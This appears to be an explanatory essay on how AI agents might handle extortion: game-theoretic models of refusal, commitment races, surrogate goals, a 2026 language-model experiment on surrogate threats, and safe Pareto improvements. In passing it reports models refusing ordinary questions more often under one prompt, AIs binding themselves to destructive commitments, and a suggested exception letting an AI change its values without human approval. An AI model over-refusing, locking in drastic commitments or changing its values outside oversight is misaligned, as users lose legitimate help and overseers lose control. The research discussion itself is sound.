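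Some unbending strategies are generous ones. With the usual payoffs, mutual cooperation gives each player 3 and mutual defection gives each 1. A generous player can ensure that it falls short of 3 by a fixed multiple, say 2, of the amount by which the other player falls short. If *X* is the extortioner's average score and *Y* the target's, the two strategies together impose

3 − *Y* = 2 × (3 − *X*) and *X* − 1 = χ × (*Y* − 1)

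which gives *X* = (4χ − 1)/(2χ − 1). This falls as χ rises. Against a target that always cooperates, the extortioner's score rises with χ instead:

| χ | Extortioner against the unbending target | Unbending target | Extortioner against constant cooperation | Constant cooperator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 2.33 | 1.67 | 3.5 | 2.25 |
| 3 | 2.2 | 1.4 | 3.73 | 1.91 |
| 10 | 2.05 | 1.11 | 4.13 | 1.31 |

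Against an extortioner that keeps χ at 2, the target that refuses to give in gets 0.58 less per round than it would by always cooperating. It recovers this loss only if the extortioner learns.

Chen and Fu then modelled an extortioner that adjusts χ in small steps towards a higher score, and it ended up fair. They also tried learning partners that could choose from a wider range of strategies. Some unbending targets led these partners to cooperate from any starting point, but with others a partner could settle on constant defection, depending on where it started.

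They also looked at payoffs where a lone cooperator loses more than the defector gains. Resistance can then leave both players worse off than mutual defection, which is closer to a real threat. In their example, mutual defection gives each player 0, mutual cooperation gives each 1, and a lone defector gets 2 while the other player loses 3. A target does better than any extortioner if it repeats its last move when that move went well and switches when it didn't. When χ is 2, the extortioner averages −0.45 and the target −0.23.

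People resist extortion in this game too. In *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner’s dilemma*, Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014) matched participants with either an extortioner or a generous partner. The extortioners beat every human opponent but earned less than the generous partners, because people refused to cooperate fully with them. Refusing reduced people's own earnings but cut the extortioner's gains by more. Giving in makes more sense against a known computer program, as in the laboratory games described earlier, because refusal can't change a fixed program's strategy.

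An AI agent in training is also learning, so it may stop resisting before the extortioner stops extorting. Chen and Fu let both sides adapt at different speeds and found that an unbending player could still enforce fairness if it remained at least partly unbending. This suggests that developers could let the simulated extortioner learn much faster than the agent. But Chen and Fu studied simple strategies in a game with known payoffs, so their results are at most a reason to try this with language models.

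### Does anyone threaten a known refuser?

Some proponents of *logical decision theories*, a family that includes functional decision theory, think that capable agents will barely need training to refuse extortion. They argue that anyone who threatens a known refuser can only lose by it, so nobody rational will make such a threat.

A commenter on Samin's post asked what such an agent does when a boulder rolls towards its car. It swerves, because boulders don't react to policies. Threateners therefore have an incentive to make themselves look like boulders. Another commenter pointed out that companies already do something similar when they put customers through to staff with no authority to negotiate. Samin replied that the agent should swerve for natural boulders but not for anything that someone turned into a boulder to make agents swerve. Nobody would then gain by becoming a boulder.

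Critics, among them Anthony DiGiovanni, reply that the threatener may have committed before it knew the target's policy, expecting a different one. The payoffs from the running example show the problem, with the threatener's result first:

| | Target's policy is to pay | Target's policy is to refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Threatener commits to the threat | 10, −10 | −5, −30 |
| Threatener makes no threat | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

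If the target fixes its policy first and the threatener sees it, the target commits to refusing and the threatener makes no threat. If the threatener commits first and the target sees that, the target does best to pay. Suppose neither can see the other, and the threatener thinks half of all targets pay. It then expects to make 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 5 = 2.5 per threat, so it threatens every target, including those that refuse. It will regret this whenever it meets a refuser. But if it backed down whenever it saw a refusal policy, every target would adopt one, so it has a reason not to look at a target's policy.

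A commenter from the Center on Long-Term Risk argued under Samin's post that any reason a target has to fix its policy without regard to the threatener's is also a reason for the threatener to do the same. The commenter allowed that something, such as cooperation among targets, might break the symmetry in their favour, but noted that other things might favour threateners. No one seems to have a formal version of logical decision theory from which these outcomes follow. When a commenter asked for one, another recalled Yudkowsky saying it was an open problem.

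The defenders are right about threateners who decide whether to make a threat after seeing the policy, but their argument doesn't cover those who decided earlier. For an agent released now, most extortionists will probably be people who can drop a scheme that isn't working, so the defenders' assumption may hold fairly well. The assumption looks much less safe when the extortionists are AI systems that can bind themselves permanently.

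### Commitment races

If whoever commits first gets the better outcome, both sides will want to commit early. In *The Commitment Races problem*, Daniel Kokotajlo (2019) describes how this could go wrong between agents that choose only by expected consequences, ignoring how a situation came about. He calls such agents both bullies and cowards because they threaten anyone who might give in, and they give in to credible threats unless they have enough reputation at stake. In the game of Chicken, where two drivers head for each other and the one who swerves loses, the first to throw out the steering wheel wins, but the drivers crash if both do it at once.

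Whether an agent commits "first", in Kokotajlo's sense, depends on how much it has learned about the other's commitments when it makes its own, not on clock time. This puts pressure on agents to commit before they have thought carefully, and an AI may have to commit while it is less wise than the people who built it.

Training an agent to resist extortion can itself be a commitment. Kokotajlo imagines two AIs that each decide to resist and heavily punish bullying. One counts any demand for more than the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, and the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. When they meet years later, their commitments lock them into all-out war.

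The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions are both reasonable ideas of fairness, but they can easily lead to different divisions. The Nash solution maximises the product of the two sides' gains, while the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction of the most it could hope for. Suppose two AIs, Alpha and Beta, divide 100 hours of computing time. Each hour is worth 1 to Alpha and 2 to Beta, but Beta has no use for more than 50 hours. The Nash solution gives them 50 hours each. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives Alpha about 67 hours and Beta about 33, so that each has two thirds of its maximum gain. If Alpha insists on 67 hours and Beta on 50, their demands total 117 hours, and each thinks the other is bullying it.

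Kokotajlo argues that threats and costly fights could be a bigger problem among AI systems, even if they are fairly rare among people. AI systems can make drastic commitments just by altering their code, others will find those commitments easier to believe, and some AI bullies may be harder to retaliate against than human ones. He isn't certain that the problem is a big one. A policy of only refusing is less dangerous than the one in his example, because two agents that decline each other's demands lose a deal but don't start a war. It becomes dangerous when one of them has already committed to doing damage.

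### When an earlier counter-threat works

Some games have the same outcome whether or not the players can commit. In *Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?*, Landis and Schwartzbach (2023) study irrevocable commitments that can depend on what others have committed to do, such as those made through a program on a blockchain. They call a game *Stackelberg resilient* if letting the players make such commitments doesn't change its outcome, whatever order they commit in.

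The simplest example is a game that is not resilient. One player chooses whether to give a coin to a second player, who then chooses whether to trigger nuclear annihilation. Without commitments, the owner keeps the coin because the second player would never carry out the threat. If the second player can commit to triggering annihilation unless it gets the coin, the owner hands it over. If the owner can first commit to keeping the coin no matter what, the threat gains the second player nothing.

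Deterrence also depends on who commits first. Landis and Schwartzbach mention the sealed letters in which a British prime minister tells submarine commanders what to do if a nuclear strike destroys the government. An order to retaliate can deter a strike. But if the enemy's spies will read the letter, and the enemy has already committed to attacking if it orders retaliation, then writing that order causes the attack. In the same way, an extortionist could commit early to damaging any agent whose developer trains it to refuse.

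Another of their examples has three players and shows an earlier counter-threat cancelling a threat. They describe it only with letters and rankings, but it can be told as a story. An extortionist can either attack a target or leave it alone. If it attacks, the target's ally decides whether to come to the rescue. If it leaves the target alone, the target decides whether to pay. They rank the four outcomes like this:

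| | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extortionist | Payment | Peace | Attack with rescue | Attack without rescue |
| Target | Peace | Attack with rescue | Payment | Attack without rescue |
| Ally | Peace | Attack without rescue | Attack with rescue | Payment |

If nobody can commit, the result is peace, because the target won't pay and the extortionist prefers peace to an attack. If the extortionist can commit first, it commits to attacking unless the target commits to paying. The ally would rather not rescue the target, so the target pays because refusing would lead to its worst outcome.

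But suppose the ally can commit before the extortionist does, and commits to a rescue if the extortionist makes that threat. The target would now rather be attacked and rescued than pay, so the threat no longer works. Making it would leave the extortionist with its third choice instead of its second, so it doesn't make the threat, and the result is peace again.

An ally that commits after both the extortionist and the target can't help. Once an attack is coming, the ally does best not to rescue anyone, and the target expects this and pays. Landis and Schwartzbach prove more generally that adding a commitment after all the others can't stop an attack that already works. A developer who trains refusal into an agent after extortionists have committed may be in the same position as the late ally.

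They also analyse two escrow contracts, which hold a buyer's payment until a sale is complete. In one, the seller can threaten not to send the item unless the buyer commits to disputing its delivery. The buyer then gets the item but loses its deposit. The seller gains nothing, so the attack assumes some malice. The other contract is resilient because an outside arbiter settles disputes and might mistakenly rule against the seller, which makes provoking a false dispute unattractive. The buyer also loses less by ignoring the threat. A developer could therefore partly protect an agent by choosing which contracts it may enter. Checking whether a contract is resilient is computationally feasible for two players who can see every move, but intractable in general with more players.

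### What refusal costs

The most direct harm from refusing comes from the threats that refusal fails to prevent. If the demand is 10 and the damage 1,000, for instance, refusing is the better policy only if refusers get less than 1% as many threats as payers. A hospital might reasonably want its agent to make an exception for catastrophic threats, but a known exception would encourage extortionists to make their threats catastrophic.

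An agent trained to refuse extortion can also end up refusing to respond to penalties it ought to respect. A commenter on Samin's post warned that an agent which ignores threats could ignore "pay your mortgage or we'll repossess your house". Samin agreed that this isn't a threat in his sense, because repossession is in the lender's interest anyway. Criminal punishment is harder for his view to handle, since the state punishes mainly to influence people. He thought that punishments that exist only to deter wouldn't work on smarter agents. A commenter replied that smart people shouldn't ignore them, because the state has an interest in following through to discourage others. In the deterrence condition, this means the state's *r* is larger than its *k*, so an agent that refuses on principle still gets fined.

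An agent that treats hard bargaining as extortion loses deals. For example, if it rejects every offer of $4 out of $10, it gets nothing from those offers. Agents that follow Yudkowsky's rule lose less, but they still lose some deals when their ideas of fairness differ. Suppose two agents each think $6 is their own fair share. When one proposes to keep $6, the other accepts with a probability just below 4/6, so just over a third of the deals fail. One commenter suspected that in complicated real negotiations the rule could be almost as bad as never giving in, unless agents revise their idea of fairness after rejections. The commenter also suspected that revising it might make them exploitable again.

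Training an agent to refuse extortion may also reduce cooperation. The agents in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* learned to cooperate partly because they were vulnerable to extortion. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* points out that a commitment never to give in harms the other party, which therefore has a reason to resist that commitment or make its own first.

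Refusal doesn't help against a threat the agent fails to recognise. An agent that refuses every stated demand will still drop a product change after a rival's secret smear campaign. Training the agent against threateners that react to its choices might work better here than training it on labelled threats, because the punishment would lower its score even if nobody announced it. But the agent would still have to notice that its own choices lead to the harm.

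Finally, refusal deters only those who know about it. A developer can announce that its agent never pays, but this is weak evidence because developers whose agents do pay would want to say the same. An extortionist can instead test the agent with repeated demands. An agent that pays a third of the time would refuse eight demands in a row only 4% of the time, so eight refusals are fairly convincing. If the extortionist carries out all eight threats, it loses 40 and the target loses 240. Copies of a model share a policy, so one public record of refusals could protect all of them, at least until the developer updates the model.

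## Can a surrogate goal reduce the harm of threats?

Training an agent to refuse threats doesn't limit the damage if someone carries one out anyway, perhaps because they committed to it before they knew the agent's policy. A *surrogate goal* is meant to limit that damage by giving threateners something harmless to threaten. The developer makes the agent care about preventing an outcome that doesn't matter to its principal, the person or company it acts for.

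According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea of surrogate goals in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann coined the term in a 2017 post. Baumann's post, *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, describes Alice, who worries that somebody will demand money by threatening to kill her. She changes her goals so that she also cares strongly about preventing the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across. She hopes that extortionists will then threaten to make the sphere instead. If she refuses to pay and they carry out the threat, she is still alive.

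*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* gives a simpler example. A competitor might threaten to spend $100 on negative advertising unless Bob leaves the local market. Bob tells his AI agent to treat the competitor burning $100 of its own money as being as bad as the advertising. The competitor can then threaten to burn the money instead and be just as likely to get its way.

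Suppose a rival demands an asset worth 50 and threatens harm of 200, which would cost the rival 20 to inflict. If the agent gives up the asset with probability 0.4, its principal loses on average

0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 200 = 20 + 120 = 140

If the rival instead threatens to burn 20 of its own money, and the agent gives in just as often, the average loss is

0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 0 = 20

The loss from concessions is 20 in both cases, because the agent is as willing to concede as before. The rival also gains the same amount from either threat. If the asset is worth 50 to the rival as well, that gain is 0.4 × 50 − 0.6 × 20 = 8 on average.

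How much the surrogate saves depends on how often the agent refuses:

| Chance of giving in | Loss from concessions | Total loss without a surrogate | Total loss with a surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 200 | 0 |
| 40% | 20 | 140 | 20 |
| 90% | 45 | 65 | 45 |
| 100% | 50 | 50 | 50 |

An agent that always gives in to threats gets no benefit from a surrogate goal. So if training an agent to respond to visible commitments makes it more likely to give in, the training also makes a surrogate goal less useful. A surrogate goal reduces harm most for an agent that always refuses, but only against threateners who aren't deterred by its refusals. With these payoffs, a rival that knew the agent gave in less than 29% of the time would have no reason to threaten it.

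How the developer instils the goal also matters. If the developer subtracts 200 from the agent's reward whenever a rival burns its money, paying scores −50 and refusing scores −200, so standard reinforcement learning would push the agent towards always paying.

### When would a threatener switch?

A surrogate goal deflects threats only if the rival believes that the agent cares about it. Baumann notes that once Alice has changed her goals, she has a reason to hide the change, since people who know about the sphere can threaten her with it. She therefore does better to announce the change before she makes it. An AI system might convince a rival more easily, because the rival could simulate it to check, or because its developer could build in the surrogate goal from the start. If the rival doesn't believe in the surrogate, it threatens the original goal and the agent responds as it always did,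 so the principal is no worse off.

The surrogate must also cost the threatener about the same. Suppose the agent gives in 40% of the time to either threat, and inflicting the original harm still costs the rival 20:

| Money the rival would have to burn | Rival's average from the surrogate threat | Rival's average from the original threat |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 14 | 8 |
| 19 | 8.6 | 8 |
| 20 | 8 | 8 |
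| 40 | −4 | 8 |

At 40, the rival sticks to the original threat. At 10, it switches, but extortion has become more profitable, so the agent may face more of it. Baumann wants the surrogate to be as close as possible to *threatener-neutral*, meaning it makes threats neither more nor less attractive. If the change hurts threateners, they could punish Alice for making it, and they would target the original goal because that is what she cares about when she decides whether to make the change.

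If the surrogate threat also costs the rival 20 to carry out, though, the rival has no reason to prefer it. The Center on Long-Term Risk suggests making it slightly cheaper, as in the row with 19, to compensate the threatener for the risk that the agent doesn't really care about the surrogate. Another option is to make the agent a little less willing to give in to the original threat. If it gives in only 35% of the time, the rival averages 4.5 from the original threat and 8 from the surrogate. But if the rival overlooks the surrogate, the principal's loss rises from 140 to 147.5.

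Keeping the two costs equal is hard because advances in mining could make platinum cheap, and some threateners may have better access to it than others. Baumann adds in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* that the two sides usually won't know exactly how attractive each threat is. Burning money avoids some of this difficulty because the agent can match the amount to what the original threat would have cost.

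An extortionist might also threaten both goals at once to increase the pressure. Baumann recommends a surrogate that has no upper limit, such as a sphere that gets worse as it gets bigger, so that the extortionist can make a bigger sphere instead of adding a death threat. A threat to kill Alice also puts pressure on her family. If her relatives have unrelated surrogate goals, or none, the extortionist may prefer the death threat because it affects more people.

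The surrogate goal shouldn't interfere with the agent's other work. An agent that objected to any burning of money might waste its principal's resources campaigning against an art installation that burns banknotes. Baumann suggests choosing a surrogate that is very rare, or making the agent care about it only when somebody uses it in a threat. The second option requires the agent to detect threats, which are difficult to tell from offers.

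Yudkowsky, who independently proposed a similar idea, thought it failed because the agent wouldn't want to keep its new goal. Once Alice cares about spheres, threats to make them are bad for her, so she has a reason to drop the goal or protect it with another surrogate. Baumann replies that she could commit to not changing her goals again, although he isn't sure how. An updateless agent wouldn't need to change its goals. If the best policy is to respond to the surrogate as though it mattered, the agent follows that policy.

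Some threateners have no reason to switch to the surrogate threat at any price. A thief who can sell stolen data for $8 would rather sell it than burn money. Someone who wants to hurt the principal wouldn't be satisfied by burning money, and an extortionist who wants to frighten other targets may need to show them real damage. A rival running a secret smear campaign can't offer to burn money instead without revealing the campaign.

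### A test with language models

*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (April 2026) tested whether a language model can respond to a surrogate threat exactly as it would to a real one. Its experiments used models from 2023 and 2024, which are well behind current ones.

The researchers used GPT-4 to write their 101 scenarios, then reviewed each one twice by hand and corrected most of them. In one scenario, a fraudulent company wants a restaurant owner to buy a listing in its business directory. In the real threat, the company says it will spread damaging rumours about the restaurant. In the surrogate threat, it says it will burn as much of its own money as spreading the rumours would have cost. Each scenario also has a pointless threat, which would cost the threatener as much to carry out as the real one.

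The researchers sampled 20 answers to each threat to estimate how often the model gave in. Their standard prompt tells the model to give in only to effective threats. This kept the test from being trivial, because a model that never gives in already treats real and surrogate threats alike.

They compared three main methods:

- **Prompting.** The prompt explained surrogate goals, gave examples of different kinds of threat, and told the model to treat the threatener burning its own money like the same amount spent on harming the user.
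- **Fine-tuning.** The researchers collected a model's answers to real threats and trained GPT-3.5 to give those answers to the matching surrogate threats. They also trained it on real threats, to keep its responses to them the same, and on refusing pointless ones. They used 69 scenarios for training and kept 32 for testing.
- **Three-step scaffolding.** A program called the model three times. The first call asked whether the text contained a surrogate threat. If it did, the second call rewrote it as an ordinary threat at the same cost. The third call asked the model how to respond to the rewritten text, or to the original if the first call had found no surrogate threat.

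The third call is separate because a model that knows it faces a surrogate threat also knows that refusing won't hurt the user, so it might refuse more often. If the first two steps of the scaffolding method work, the model that makes the decision never sees the surrogate threat. The researchers also tried fine-tuning GPT-3.5 for the rewriting step, using 71 scenarios for training and 30 for testing.

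To measure success, they took the difference between the probability of giving in to the surrogate threat after the change and the probability of giving in to the real threat before it. They squared this difference and averaged it over the scenarios. But chance alone makes samples of 20 answers differ. Two models that both give in exactly 40% of the time would differ by about 12 percentage points on average. The researchers therefore subtracted an estimate of this noise:

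(difference in observed rates)² − (estimated sampling variance of each rate, added together)

If a model gave in to the real threat 8 times out of 20 and to the surrogate 10 times out of 20, the squared difference would be 0.01. Subtracting the correction of about 0.026 would give an estimate of about −0.016. A true squared difference can't be negative, but the estimate is correct on average, so it is useful over many scenarios. A true average squared difference of 0.001 corresponds to a difference of about 3 percentage points.

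Fine-tuning matched the ordinary responses best. Scaffolding did almost as well, and the simple prompt did much worse. This is fairly good evidence that the first two methods work on this kind of scenario. However, the evidence for fine-tuning comes from only one model. GPT-3.5 also refused the rewriting step so often that there were scaffolding results for only 55 of its 101 scenarios. Training GPT-3.5 on its own answers worked better than training it on GPT-4's.

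The researchers then checked whether the methods had changed anything else. They wrote 1,216 scenarios in which the model could prevent money from burning but nobody was making a threat. Some were deliberately tricky, such as one in which a bush fire was "threatening" a house full of cash.

| Method | Approximate change in behaviour in the scenarios without threats |
|---|---|
| Three-step scaffolding | 1–5% at most, depending on the model |
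| Prompt, with written reasoning | A little over 5% |
| Fine-tuning | 9% |
| Prompt, without written reasoning | Over 10% |

Fine-tuning and scaffolding left responses to real threats nearly unchanged and did not make the models more willing to give in to pointless ones. The simple prompt did worse on real threats and gave inconsistent results on pointless ones. It sharply lowered Claude 3 Opus's scores on standard tests of ability, apparently because the model refused more questions, but didn't lower GPT-4's. The other methods had little or no effect on those tests. The prompt also lowered some models' scores on a test of truthfulness and made GPT-4 refuse far more often to say whether it agreed with statements about goals and values.

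Overall, the researchers favour scaffolding, but newer models might follow the simple prompt better, so the ranking of the methods may not last. Scaffolding also has the advantage that if the model's readiness to pay later changes, its responses to surrogate threats would change too, whereas a fine-tuned model might keep responding to them at the old rate.

The experiment had no actual threatener. The scenarios specified that the company would threaten to burn money and that this would cost as much as the original threat, so the results don't show whether a real extortionist would believe the agent and switch to threatening to burn money, or whether the principal would lose less. The researchers suggest measuring how much other agents can extract with each kind of threat.

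The models also had only two possible responses, giving in or refusing. A real business might answer negative advertising with its own campaign, but it isn't clear what the equivalent response to burning money would be. If a threat against one company also harms a third party, burning money instead may spare that party and so change how it behaves.

### Bargaining as if the harm were real

Oesterheld and Conitzer (2022) generalize the idea in *Safe Pareto improvements for delegated game playing*. A *safe Pareto improvement* is a change to how agents bargain that leaves every party at least as well off, whatever their original strategies were. In their model, each principal sends a representative to play a game. The principals can agree to limit their representatives to some of the available strategies and to have them value outcomes differently than the principals do.

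The result depends on the assumptions that the representatives don't use strategies that are always worse than an alternative, and that they play two games the same way if the games differ only in their labels.

Suppose bandits ambush a caravan carrying $10 worth of goods. If the caravan gives in, $2 worth of goods gets trampled and the two sides split the rest. If it resists, they destroy the goods and injure each other. Each side also spends $1 on food. Now suppose the bandits come unarmed, but both sides' representatives act as though the weapons were there. The caravan's result comes first in each cell:

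| | Armed raid | How the representatives value an unarmed raid | What the principals get from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caravan gives in | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |
| Caravan resists | −2, −2 | −2, −2 | 9, −1 |

The representatives face the same choice as before, so they should behave the same way. Both sides gain from the change whether the caravan gives in or resists, and the outcome is the same as before if the bandits leave the caravan alone.

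The main objection is that the principals know the bandits are unarmed. If the bandits come unarmed, the merchant who owns the caravan gets 9 by telling it to resist and only 4 by telling it to give in, so the merchant tells it to resist. The bandits still do better unarmed than armed against a caravan that resists, but they get −1 instead of the 3 they got from armed raids.

Bandits who foresee this and can visibly commit first will keep their weapons, and the caravan will give in as before. Bandits who can earn 1 by farming may give up banditry, which seems a good result. But the other side could be rangers with the same payoffs, who keep monsters off the road and charge for it. If the rangers leave, the merchant would lose 1 by using the road and so stays at home. The merchant then gets 0 and the rangers get 1, whereas each used to get 3.

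This can happen without anyone intending it. If many merchants send agents along the road, those whose agents resist more often will earn more, and others will copy them. Similarly, a developer who gave an agent a surrogate goal might gradually come to prefer versions that bargain harder.

Defenders reply that, besides promising to treat unarmed bandits like armed ones, the merchant could promise to resist only as often as if all bandits were armed. The bandits would then lose nothing by leaving their weapons at home. But the second promise is difficult to keep, because once unarmed raids are common, it is hard to know how often the merchant would have resisted if all bandits were armed.

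Another suggestion is for two principals to send lawyers to negotiate for them and sign a contract that pays each lawyer according to the pretend payoffs. The lawyers would bargain as though the harm were real, even if they knew it wasn't and their clients urged them to hold out. A client could still hire a tougher lawyer, although it may be hard to know in advance who is tough. AI agents could avoid some of these problems if their principals adopted the surrogate goal and handed over every relevant decision at the same time.

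The objection shows that the effect of surrogate goals depends on whether the principals can adjust to them, not that surrogate goals never work. Developers of commercial agents retrain their models often, so they will have many chances to adjust.

### What the agent would have done otherwise

Before threatening a surrogate goal, a rival will want some assurance that the agent won't bargain harder as a result. The Center on Long-Term Risk gives two candidate conditions for this in its research agenda on safe Pareto improvements. *Participation independence* means that the agent makes the same demands as it would if the other side hadn't taken part in the arrangement. *Foreknowledge independence* means that the agent makes the same demands as it would if it had known beforehand that the other side wouldn't take part.

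An agent can meet the first condition without meeting the second. Suppose that the developer in the earlier example expects most rivals to use the surrogate, and so lowers the agent's chance of giving in from 40% to 30% for everyone:

| | Principal's loss if the rival uses the surrogate | Principal's loss if it doesn't | Rival's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent gives in 40% of the time | 20 | 140 | 8 |
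| Agent gives in 30% of the time | 15 | 155 | 1 |

The agent treats every rival alike, so it satisfies participation independence. A rival gets 1 whether or not it uses the surrogate, so it loses nothing by using it. But the developer would have kept the rate at 40% if it had known that the rival would ignore the surrogate, so the agent violates foreknowledge independence. The principal is then worse off against a rival that ignores the surrogate.

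The group thinks the case for participation independence is fairly simple, because the other side is no worse off than if it had refused. It is less sure of the case for foreknowledge independence, though some researchers think this property is important. One advantage of foreknowledge independence is that an agent that satisfies it won't do more harm than before when it meets someone who ignores the surrogate.

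If foreknowledge independence is necessary, the order of commitments probably matters a great deal. An agent that already has the surrogate goal cares whether surrogate threats are carried out, so it has no reason to bargain harder than before. A principal who sets the agent's demands first, knowing that the surrogate goal will come later, doesn't care about the surrogate and may demand too much. This suggests that a developer should give the agent its surrogate goal before deciding how it will respond to threats. Baumann reaches a similar conclusion about measures that hurt threateners, such as a commitment never to give in, because any punishment for those measures may then fall on the surrogate.

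Other arrangements can reduce the damage from conflict without changing what anyone demands. The agenda describes two AIs negotiating over the values of a successor. One demands a 50% share, and the other demands 80% and will set off a doomsday device if it doesn't get it. Under a *renegotiation* arrangement, both keep their demands, but if they fail to agree, they both try to take over without using the device, which is still a conflict but a less destructive one. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) defines renegotiation as replacing an outcome that wastes value with one that is better for both sides, if both sides' programs allow it.

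The parties may disagree about which improvement to use, which brings back the bargaining problem. The Center on Long-Term Risk reports that, under certain assumptions, each agent prefers to take part in a renegotiation that leaves nobody worse off than if they had fully conceded to the other side's demands. These assumptions include that agents don't expect others to punish them for taking part, and that each can verify how the other's commitment would have responded to different commitments. A surrogate goal might need less checking, since the other side would only have to verify that the agent has the goal and makes the decisions itself.

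*Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) studies promises that others can check by watching what happens in the game. One kind is disarmament, a promise not to take certain actions. Such promises might help when nobody can inspect an agent's code or weights, but the other side learns of a broken promise only afterwards.

Even a verified safe Pareto improvement may not be the best choice. Oesterheld himself has pointed out that it beats the agents' default way of bargaining but not necessarily every other strategy. For example, an agent whose refusals deter most threats might do better by always refusing than by improving on a default of giving in 40% of the time.

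The Center on Long-Term Risk expects advanced AI systems to use safe Pareto improvements by default, but worries that early decisions could rule them out. An AI might lock in an incompatible commitment before considering the alternatives, as in the commitment races described earlier. A developer might also forbid its AI to change its values without human approval. This is a sensible rule against misalignment, but it would prevent the AI from adopting a surrogate goal when it can't consult anyone. The group suggests an exception for surrogate goals in that case. It also plans to test whether current models recommend irreversible commitments too readily. The group says that, in its experience, current models mostly reason poorly about safe Pareto improvements, even with plenty of background material.
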